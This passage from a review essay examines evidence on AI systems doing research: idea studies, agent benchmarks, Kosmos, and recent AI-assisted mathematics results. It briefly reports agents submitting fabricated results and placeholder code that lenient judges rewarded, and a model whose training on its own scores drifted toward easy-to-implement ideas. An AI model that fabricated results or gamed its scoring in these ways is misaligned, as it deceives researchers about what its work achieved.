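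There were reasons for caution even then. Most of the experts had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43 percent of their past ideas, so the AI's ideas were not being compared with their best work. The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Their overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

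In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a human or AI idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the method. A panel of 58 reviewers, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and code.

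| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four criteria. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they ended up worse than the human ideas.

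Part of the drop is probably due to chance. The AI ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while all the AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. The human ideas in the second study had scored slightly below the 5.1 average for all human ideas. When a sample's early scores happen to be high, its later scores tend to fall, whatever happens in between. Measured from the full averages instead, the AI ideas lost about 1.4 points on effectiveness and the human ideas 0.3. That gap is smaller than the published one but still large.

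Poor implementation is an unlikely explanation, because the reviewers rated the code equally good for both kinds of idea and the projects about equally faithful to the original proposals. The people implementing AI ideas did spend fewer hours on average, 94 compared with 113. Six AI ideas called for expensive studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but excluding these ideas did not change the result.

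Si and colleagues conclude that the reviewers had judged the proposals assuming the methods would work. After seeing the results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The ideas themselves were a bottleneck, and competent engineering revealed their weaknesses but did not fix them. This complicates the speedrun result, in which the ideas were sound and the engineering failed. The finding also applies to a narrow kind of research, since every idea concerned how to prompt a language model.

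### Feeding results back into the ideas

The next step was to give the AI the results of its ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human researchers with an automatic system. For each idea, a language model writes ten versions of the code change, with up to two chances to repair any version that doesn't fit the existing program. The system runs the first version that fits and reports the score.

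The experiments used two tasks. One was based on the NanoGPT speedrun, and the other was to improve a method for training a small model to solve math problems, starting from 48.0 percent accuracy.

One test, run before any feedback was added, comes close to varying engineering skill alone. On the mathematics task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet successfully ran 84 percent of its own ideas, while GPT-5 successfully ran 42 percent of the ideas it tried to implement from Claude. On the speedrun, the figures were 90 and 78 percent. Changing the coder can therefore halve the number of ideas that get tested, although Claude may also have found its own proposals easier to understand.

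Si and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search similar to AlphaEvolve's. In each round, they gave the model earlier ideas and their scores. On the speedrun task, GPT-5 found better solutions with this feedback than when it proposed the same number of ideas (up to 240) without it.

On the mathematics task, the search raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, just above the 68.8 percent achieved by the best student in a Stanford graduate course that had set the same problem. The winning solution, found in the second round, simplified the training method and carefully tuned its settings. On the speedrun, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry took only 2.1. The AI saved almost half as many minutes as the best human entry, but it made training 1.8 times faster, compared with 17 times for the human entry.

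Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better solutions as the rounds went on, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

Si and colleagues also tried a second kind of feedback, training a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on the scores of its own ideas. Its average score on the mathematics task rose from 25 to 34 percent, with failed ideas counted as zero, but its best ideas did not improve. On the speedrun, two simple changes accounted for 51 of its 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 of 128 by the end. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, so the training appears to have rewarded the model for proposing ideas that were easy to implement. A system that is weak at implementing ideas can therefore make them worse through training, as well as wasting good ones.

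The models did all this without searching the literature, yet several of their ideas closely resembled those in papers from the previous three months. Si and colleagues did not try to measure how original the ideas were, but the resemblance suggests that models can reach some ideas in the current literature from what they already know.

### Results from newer models

A serious objection to these experiments is that most of them used models that are now out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 survey, reports large gains on two benchmarks. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the published code of scientific papers, the best score rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025. On a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 17 to 64 percent between October 2024 and February 2026.

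Some of this progress came from the software around the models. *CORE-Bench Hard*'s maintainers report that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, than with their own agent software. They have now declared the benchmark solved.

The closest current evidence for the speedrun comes from the AI company Prime Intellect, which used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Entrants in this version may change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights) and a few related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks. Both agents beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and the Claude agent got down to 2,930.

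Prime Intellect followed this with 153 runs of 18 models, starting from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The human record in this comparison was 2,600 steps. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82 percent of the gap. It had closed 41 percent after the first day and took more than another week to reach 82 percent. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 percent and Qwen3.8-Max 25 percent.

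Zhao and colleagues' agents recovered less than 20 percent without hints, so the best new models are far better at this kind of work. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the newer agents had days to work, faced a narrower task and may have learned about published records in training. Qwen3.8-Max scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on Qwen's PaperBench comparison but closed less than a third as much of the speedrun gap. A model's skill at writing code that looks right for a known method is evidently a poor guide to how well it will do when it has to choose experiments and learn from them for days.

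Prime Intellect found that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled ones in the literature. The best models seem to have won by testing and combining known methods well. This is consistent with knowledge and engineering working together, but also with massive search. No run tested between these explanations by removing the models' knowledge of the literature.

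The study in which people carried out the ideas is harder to repeat with newer models, because it took about 4,400 hours of expert work. ScientistTwo, the Google agent that often beat the best published human results, suggests that newer systems produce many ideas that hold up when tested. But it reports the ideas left after a long process of trial and selection, whereas Si and colleagues gave each idea a single attempt. An agent that can discard failed ideas with little effort can succeed even if most of its ideas are still worse than they look.

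## Scores for reading, analysis and complete research

Benchmarks now score language models separately on reading papers, analysing data, writing code and carrying out whole research projects. If whole projects depend on the first three abilities, a model's scores on those should predict its score on whole projects. For a system that combines reading with analysis, experts can also check whether its errors are most common in conclusions drawn from papers, from data or from both together.

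### Kosmos

Edison Scientific released such a system, Kosmos, in November 2025. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it assigns up to ten tasks to agents that either search the literature or analyse the data. It stores summaries of their results in a shared record, called a "world model", which it uses to choose the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run. At the end of a run, it writes three or four reports, citing a paper or a piece of analysis for every statement.

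In one run, Kosmos had to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease damages early, are vulnerable to ageing. An analysis agent found that a gene called *Atp10a* was much more active in these neurons than in hardier ones. A literature search then found that the gene makes a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. Further analysis showed that this gene and nine related ones became less active with age. Kosmos proposed that the fats then end up on the outside of the neuron, where they are known to signal immune cells to eat the neuron. Mitchener and colleagues found a similar trend in data from human patients, but this does not yet establish the mechanism.

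This back-and-forth between papers and data is much like what forecasters have in mind, but the literature search contributed less in other runs. When Kosmos studied chilled mouse brains, the data analysis had already found the main result, and the literature search mostly confirmed that it was plausible. Mitchener and colleagues did not report any runs without the literature agent, so it is unclear how many of the discoveries depended on it.

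Expert scientists marked each of 102 statements from three representative Kosmos reports as supported or refuted, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Reconstructed count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |

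Mitchener and colleagues give only the percentages. The counts in the table are a reconstruction that fits all three percentages, the total of 102 statements and the overall accuracy of 79.4 percent (81 of 102).

The 57.9 percent for synthesis measures only whether the inference was reasonable, because the experts were told to assume that the context of each synthesis statement was correct. It therefore leaves out errors in the findings behind the synthesis. If errors were independent, a synthesis that rested on one finding from the data and one from the literature would have correct premises about 70 percent of the time (0.855 × 0.821), and both the premises and the inference would be correct about 41 percent of the time (0.70 × 0.579).

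Nineteen synthesis statements are too few to be confident about this. The interval for their accuracy runs from 36 to 77 percent and overlaps the intervals for the other two types. Experts judged 70 of the other 83 statements accurate, and by Fisher's exact test a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. But the test assumes that the statements are independent, and one bad line of reasoning in a report can produce several bad statements. The experts also applied different standards, since a literature statement could pass with parts of it unresolved. The audit suggests but does not establish that synthesis is the weak step in Kosmos.

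Some of the failures may also have little to do with combining papers and data. One refuted statement concerned a type of fat that made up 31 percent of a group of brain fats in chilled mice and 30 percent in warm ones. Kosmos presented the increase as a way of protecting cells from the cold. The expert doubted that such a small change mattered, especially as untreated mice fell in between. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, which is a failure of judgement that more reading might not fix.

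Seven scientists who tried the system estimated that a run did the equivalent of 6.14 months of their own research, according to Edison's announcement, also titled *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025). A second estimate assumes 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each of 166 analyses, which comes to 707 hours, or about four months. Both figures measure effort, not the value of the results. Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge that Kosmos often goes down "rabbit holes", and that longer runs are more likely to do so. Their list of seven discoveries is better evidence of value. Three repeat findings that people had already made, and the other four include a new analytical method.

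### Answering questions from the literature

Agents have been good at finding facts in papers for some time. FutureHouse, the organisation that Edison grew out of, built PaperQA2, a literature agent that answered LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions. *Aviary* (2024) reports that PaperQA2 matched human accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and exceeded human precision (the share correct among the questions it chose to answer). Accuracy and precision can differ greatly. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports an accuracy of 36.7 percent and a precision of 76.5 percent for the original PaperQA, which must therefore have attempted only about 48 percent of the questions.

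General-purpose models have since caught up with these specialised tools. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 75 of the LitQA2 questions. GPT-5 in a simple agent answered 82.7 percent correctly, compared with 72.0 and 74.7 percent for two of FutureHouse's agents. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the specialised software still helps.

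Each of these questions can be answered from a single paper, so they test reading more than synthesis. A better test is to write a long answer that draws on many papers. OpenScholar, a system built for this, retrieves passages from the literature and writes an answer with citations. Bragg and colleagues tested a small version of it on 100 computer-science questions from real users. An AI judge scored each answer on whether it covered the necessary points and stayed relevant, and whether its citations supported its claims.

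OpenScholar scored 58.0 out of 100 and cost less than half a cent per question. GPT-5 in a simple agent scored 79.8. The best system scored 88.7 but cost $2.93 per question. It is a specialised tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where most of the AstaBench team works. The automatic scores are only a rough guide to quality. When experts compared answers and had a clear favourite, the scores matched their preference 68 percent of the time.

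Finding every relevant paper is harder for agents. On a set of difficult search requests, Ai2's best tool scored 39.7 and GPT-5 scored 26.4. Ai2 deliberately included many requests that an earlier version of its tool had failed on, which partly explains the low scores.

### Analysing real data

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a test of how well an agent analyzes messy biological data. Experts wrote 99 questions whose answers don't depend on interpretation, such as which gene the experimenters switched off in some of the samples, or which virus infected a patient. The agent gets the data, standard software and access to biological databases, and only its final answer counts.

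Up to five experts tried each of the 99 questions; 76 were solved by at least one expert, and 23 by none. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.4 percent of the time on the questions experts had solved and 23.5 percent of the time on the rest. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, reached about 30 percent on the questions no expert had solved.

Anthropic correctly concludes that Claude outperforms panels of experts on some of the hardest tasks, but those tasks are defined as ones no expert solved, so any success would beat them. Over all 99 questions, the figures for Opus 4.6 work out to about 65 percent solved, while 77 percent were solved by at least one expert. This comparison favors the experts, because they had up to five chances and the model's figure is for a single attempt.

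Opus 4.6's successes on the hard questions were also less reliable. The model tried every question five times. Of the questions that people could solve and the model solved at least once, it got 86 percent right at least four times. Of the hard questions it solved at least once, it got 44 percent right at least four times and another 44 percent right only once or twice. A lucky success is useful if an evaluator can recognise it, but much less useful to a scientist who has five different answers and no way to check them.

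Anthropic attributes some of Claude's successes on the hard questions to combining live analysis with what it remembered about biology. A human expert would have needed to link several databases or do a meta-analysis to get the same information. This is plausibly a case of literature knowledge and engineering skill helping each other, and experiments that only remove a search tool would not measure it. But nobody has tested the same model without that knowledge. On at least one of the easier questions, Claude's prior knowledge led it to the wrong answer.

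Newer models do this kind of analysis much more reliably. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a leaderboard updated in November, gives 81.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 79.6 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 60.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from February. Its error counts imply that it used 90 questions instead of 99, so these scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Vals AI also found that models stated the vast majority of their wrong answers with confidence.

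### Whole projects

AstaBench is the most useful benchmark for comparing individual research skills with complete research, because it scores the same models on both. It has more than 2,400 problems in four categories: literature, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. Agents get standard tools, and the literature search returns only papers from before a cut-off date, so that no agent scores higher merely because it has access to a better collection of papers.

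In the complete projects, the agent gets a research question about AI and detailed steps for investigating it. It must write the code, run the experiments and produce a report, which an AI judge marks against a list of requirements. In 2025 the best agents completed about 70 percent of the steps but finished every step in at most 5 percent of projects. Bragg and colleagues explain the gap with the same multiplication as in the O-ring model: if an agent has a 70 percent chance of completing each of ten steps, it has about a 3 percent chance of completing them all.

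Even the partial scores may have been too generous. A baseline agent called Faker, whose name suggests that it makes up its results, averaged about 32 percent on the complete projects, compared with 28 percent for OpenAI's o3 with standard tools. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) introduced a stricter judge that is better at catching fabricated results and placeholder code.

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents SGI-Bench, another benchmark that separates the stages of research. It has more than 1,000 problems from ten fields, covering literature research, ideas, experiments and the interpretation of results. The best model scored about 30 out of 100 overall. In literature research, models often got individual steps right, but their final answers were exactly right only 10 to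 20 percent of the time.

Many of those literature questions require calculations with figures from several sources, and the models often failed at the numerical reasoning. It is hard to say whether this is a failure of literature synthesis or of engineering skill. In the computing experiments, the models' code usually ran but often produced the wrong result, as also happened when agents tried to reproduce published simulations. SGI-Bench uses separate problems to score each stage, so it can't show how a mistake in one stage affects the next.

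Scores on longer scientific tasks have risen quickly since then. Terminal-Bench released 70 scientific workflows in August 2026, including simulations, proofs and data analysis. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5, completed 30.0 percent. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page now lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3 percent. The launch scores were low partly because reviewers had selected tasks that were difficult for the leading models of the time. The workflows also cover less than a complete project, because scientists choose the question and interpret the results.

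### Do good parts predict a good whole?

Bragg and colleagues ran nine models in the same simple agent software, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model | Literature | Coding | Data analysis | Complete projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 23.2 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5 | 54.6 | 55.0 | 30.5 | 36.1 |
| o3 | 46.8 | 49.3 | 33.7 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.4 | 32.4 | 30.5 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.5 | 50.5 | 26.9 | 12.6 |
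| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36.2 | 22.4 | 24.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 18.3 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.8 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 26.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Calculated from this table, the score for complete projects has a correlation of 0.81 with the literature score, 0.79 with the coding score and 0.65 with the data analysis score. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would be none.) These figures are very imprecise because there are only nine models, and the 95 percent interval for literature runs from about 0.3 to 0.96.

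The high figure for literature is weak support for the forecasters, because the complete projects came with no tool for searching papers and the instructions already laid out the steps. Skill at finding and combining papers could therefore have made little direct difference. Literature scores still predicted success as well as coding scores did, even though the projects required coding. The most likely explanation is that better models are better at everything. Literature and coding scores correlate at 0.85, so either one mostly measures a model's general ability.

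The same problem prevents these scores from revealing an interaction. Four of the models happen to form a rough version of the two-by-two test, with their scores for complete projects in the cells:

| | Weaker coding | Stronger coding |
|---|---|---|
| Literature score about 36 | 4.6 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 12.6 (GPT-5 mini) |
| Literature score about 46 | 17.1 (GPT-4.1) | 28.0 (o3) |

The interaction is 28.0 − 17.1 − 12.6 + 4.6 = +2.9, which is well within the margin of error. But Claude Sonnet 4 has almost the same literature and coding scores as o3, and replacing o3 with it in the last cell gives an interaction of +20.6. Some other difference between the two models therefore matters more here than any interaction between the two abilities. Sonnet 4 and o3 might differ in persistence on long tasks, or the judge, which was also a Claude model, may have preferred Claude's work.

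Results from April 2026 also show that a model can lead in separate skills without leading on complete projects. Ai2 reports that GPT-5.5 led the other new models in coding and data analysis, and narrowly in literature, but Claude Opus 4.7 did better on complete projects. Opus 4.7 also beat Opus 4.6 by 10.2 points on complete projects, despite doing slightly worse at coding. It took 54 percent more steps, so some of its advantage may come from working for longer. A Claude model was again the judge, but a preference for Claude is a less convincing explanation for a difference between two Claude models.

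Correlations can also depend on a few weak models. Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) gives agents the raw data and general plan from each of 20 published biology studies and checks whether they can reproduce the results. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 0.523 out of 1. Ten of the models also appear on Vals AI's leaderboard for BioMysteryBench, which asks short questions, and their scores on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.78. Without the two weakest models, the correlation falls to about −0.1. Claude Opus 5, for instance, tied for third on the short questions but came 13th of 20 models on the full studies. The short questions can separate weak models from strong ones but give little help in choosing among the strong ones.

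A more informative comparison keeps the model the same and changes the software around it. Bragg and colleagues ran two of the nine models in both the simple agent and Panda, Ai2's specialised research agent. On complete projects, GPT-4.1 scored 17 percent in the simple agent and 38 percent in Panda, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 46 and 69 percent. Neither model had become better at reading or coding, so the gains of 21 and 23 points must have come from how Panda organised the work or from how much it spent. Panda spent about 60 times as much per project as the simple agent with GPT-4.1, and 16 times as much with Sonnet 4.

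## Solved problems in mathematics and computing

A benchmark question already has an answer, so even a perfect score can't show that a system would find anything new. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) makes this point about the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, where several AI models solved five of the six problems. Since then, AI has settled famous questions that no person had answered.

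Reports on these cases often describe where the ideas came from, what the system had to work out or build, and how people checked the result. They can show whether one ability alone was ever enough to solve a problem, although they are not ablations.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by counting those at a longer distance, then shrinking the grid until that distance became 1.

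Suppose neighbouring grid points are 1 apart. By Pythagoras's theorem, two points are √65 apart if the squares of the horizontal and vertical gaps between them add up to 65. Since 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, each point far from the edge has 16 others at this distance. Replacing 65 with a number that has more prime factors of the right kind gives each such point even more others at the same distance.

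| Squared distance | Prime factors | Other points at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

Each new prime doubles the number of points at the chosen distance, but it also multiplies the squared distance, so the grid has to be larger. Only primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 will work, and there are few small ones. Each doubling therefore requires enlarging the grid by a larger factor than the last, and the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In 1984 three mathematicians proved that the exponent can't exceed 4/3, and neither bound improved much for the next four decades.

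OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The company had given a collection of Erdős problems to a general-purpose model that had no special training for mathematics and no software to guide its search for a proof. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof that mathematicians have checked.

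The proof starts from Erdős's grid. The grid's points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). This kind of splitting gives a grid point its extra partners. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with number fields, larger systems that behave like spaces with many dimensions. In a field with enough dimensions, one ordinary prime, such as 101, can split into as many small factors as the proof needs.

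Two other quantities could cancel this gain. One is the discriminant, which measures how thinly the field's whole numbers are spread. It usually grows too fast as dimensions are added, but number theorists know how to build infinite towers of fields in which it grows slowly enough. The other is the number of classes into which products of the prime factors fall. Two products in the same class can be combined to give a number exactly one unit from zero. Since there are far more products than classes, many products must share a class, so the field contains a huge number of such numbers. Adding one of them to a point gives another point one unit away.

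With f dimensions, the construction has at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs, where B is larger than A. If, for example, A were 100 and B were 110, one dimension would give 1.1 pairs per point and 100 dimensions would give about 14,000. The number of pairs would grow as n^1.02 for n points, and any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture. In Alon and colleagues' worked example, the actual exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10^−38, though Will Sawin, one of the nine authors, has since shown that an excess of 0.014 is possible.

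### Where nine mathematicians placed the originality

Most of the ideas had already been published. Alon and colleagues trace the argument about classes to work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and the towers to Golod and Shafarevich, with later refinements by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Other mathematicians had used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. The new idea was to let the number of dimensions grow without limit in a problem about the flat plane.

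The nine authors also wrote separate reflections, and they disagree about how original the construction was. Arul Shankar credits the model with an ingenious idea of its own. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. Bloom argues that people missed it because a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something that Erdős believed, expect number fields to help, and know the relevant theory. If one mathematician in ten met each of these four conditions independently, only one in 10,000 would meet them all.

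Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints would include looking for a counterexample and trying fields of increasing dimension. Gowers suspects the full set would be fairly short, because an expert could look up many of the remaining ideas.

Melanie Matchett Wood goes furthest in this direction. She believes that the experts who wrote the paper would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one. Nobody had a reason to do so. On this view, the model combined knowledge that people already had but had never applied to this problem, much like the outsiders who won scientific contests by bringing solutions from their own fields.

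Jacob Tsimerman's experience is evidence against Wood's view. Tsimerman has the right expertise and had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields, but with a limited number of dimensions. Letting the number grow had seemed too daunting, because most of the many ways to set up the construction fail. Sawin explains that the literature gave so little encouragement because, in the most natural generalisation of the grid, every choice of field gives the same main rate of growth, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of fields. Tsimerman thinks AI may be better at working longer on unpromising approaches without getting overwhelmed. Shankar's reading of the model's reasoning fits this, since the model went through a vast range of ideas before it reached the right one and then worked it out methodically.

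The model therefore needed to know the literature, but it still had a great deal to work out. Engineering skill, in the sense of writing code or running simulations, seems to have played almost no part, because the model produced the mathematics in one attempt and people checked it by reading. AlphaEvolve's records, by contrast, came from engineering, with little use of the literature. Together, these results are strong evidence that not every hard problem needs both abilities.

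### One agent to find a proof and another to check it

A team at Peking University solved Anderson's problem, an open question in algebra, in April 2026 by dividing the work between two AI agents. The first used a search engine for theorems to find an argument in ordinary mathematical language. The second turned that argument into about 19,000 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

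The first agent's job was mostly literature synthesis and the second's mostly engineering, so this is the clearest division of the two abilities among the solved problems. The second agent would have had nothing to translate without the first agent's argument, but a human expert could have checked that argument in the second agent's place. For a proof of moderate length, the engineering mainly replaces a referee. It becomes much more valuable when a proof is too long for anyone to read.

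The division also leaves open how much the search engine added to what the first agent's language model remembered from its training.

### Erdős problems that were already solved

Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and they have become a common test for AI. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. The solutions were in existing papers. Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

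The announcement was wrong about what the model had done, but finding those papers was useful. A solution can go unnoticed for decades if its author used different terms or proved the result as a step towards something else. Once someone finds it, the problem is solved for anyone who needs the answer, so search alone was enough in these cases.

Original proofs followed, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps a public record that separates them from cases in which AI only located earlier work. An entry can change category if someone finds an overlooked precedent for a proof that seemed original. These corrections make the record valuable, because the only practical test for leakage from the training data is for people to keep searching for earlier versions.

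Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes one of the later solutions, in which Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem about a generalisation of prime numbers, and the model solved it. Price did not need to know the literature, though the model had presumably learned much of it in training. A team that included Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli took a different approach, building an agent whose language model proposes strategies while Lean checks each step. The agent solved nine open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

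These two successes used very different amounts of engineering. Price used only a chat with a language model, while Kohli's team had a proof checker that could automatically reject a bad step. The results don't show which method is better because Price and Kohli's team worked on different problems.

### Records that needed mostly engineering

In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, a published challenge number of about 270 digits that is the product of two large primes. The difficulty of factoring such numbers protects much of the world's encrypted data. The public record had been 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used its agent Devin to raise the record to 862 bits on September 3, and Weis reached 896 bits 16 days later.

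The factoring was mainly an achievement of engineering and computing power, since the mathematics behind it has been public for decades. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, then used machines that would otherwise have been idle. The answer was easy to check by multiplying the two factors.

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, needed even less from the literature. Sumner supervised Claude as it translated about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The new program had to do what the old one did, so the work required little discovery and the result could be judged against the original.

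Both projects would have taken people much longer, and they matter to forecasts about how quickly AI can build things. They are weaker evidence about discovery because neither required a new idea about what to build.

### Recombination or new theory

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August 2026 essay on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, divided AI's mathematical successes into two categories. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. Others applied known techniques to problems where experts had not thought of using them. The essay argued that AI was strong at searching and recombining but had not yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

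The main counterexample the essay discusses is to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions built from polynomials. The conjecture is that if such a function meets a certain condition, another function of the same kind can always undo it. A function that meets the condition but sends two different inputs to the same output would refute the conjecture. Fortune covered the AI-generated counterexample in July. It was quick to verify but hard to find among a vast number of possibilities. The essay attributes the success to a mixture of learned intuition and extensive computer search.

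Gowers had made a similar distinction in May. On first hearing about the unit distance result, Gowers mistook it for a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether human mathematicians would soon be finished. Gowers was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because a proof seemed to need a major new idea, whereas a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Even so, Gowers expected that AI would soon solve problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

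The essay was a fair description of the results its authors had seen, and they expected its central distinction to disappear fairly soon. Several tests of that distinction followed in the next few months.

**Faster algorithms.** In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published an improved version of a proof from an internal Anthropic model that refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the number of steps must grow essentially as n² for a list of n numbers, but the new exponent is 1.9992. The other concerns finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. Both improvements are tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, the change to the 3SUM exponent alone would cut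 the work by less than 2 percent. But many other results in the field relied on the assumption that no such improvement was possible.

A new algorithm can refute an assumption just as a counterexample can, so these results fit the essay's first category. OpenAI's work on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, fits less well. In October OpenAI published an algorithm that needs slightly fewer than the usual n log n steps. In November it proved that, in a standard model of computation, the best possible number is about n√(log n). An algorithm can show that this many steps are enough, but proving that fewer are not requires ruling out every faster algorithm, which a search for examples can't do. The proof could still have recombined known techniques, and its form alone doesn't show whether it did.

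**Equations for fluids.** We know more about where the ideas came from in the recent work on fluids. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can lead to infinite speeds in a finite time. In September, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University showed, with substantial help from AI, that this can happen in several key equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) describes their argument as an extension of an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown this only with a less smooth force. The approach repeatedly adds small, rapid waves to a solution and lets the slower motion amplify them.

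In November Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force, including for the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use for real liquids and gases. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes experts had expected. It first uses a computer to construct an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby.

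This is the best example in mathematics of the combination that forecasters have in mind. The literature supplied a strategy, but nobody could use it until they could carry out a demanding numerical construction and prove strict limits on its errors. It is also a case of recombination, since the strategy was already known but had been too difficult to complete.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test of the essay's argument. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of what is now called the Riemann zeta function all lie on a single line. If true, this would mean that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they can be. In March 2026 Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician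 just solved math’s most famous problem*.

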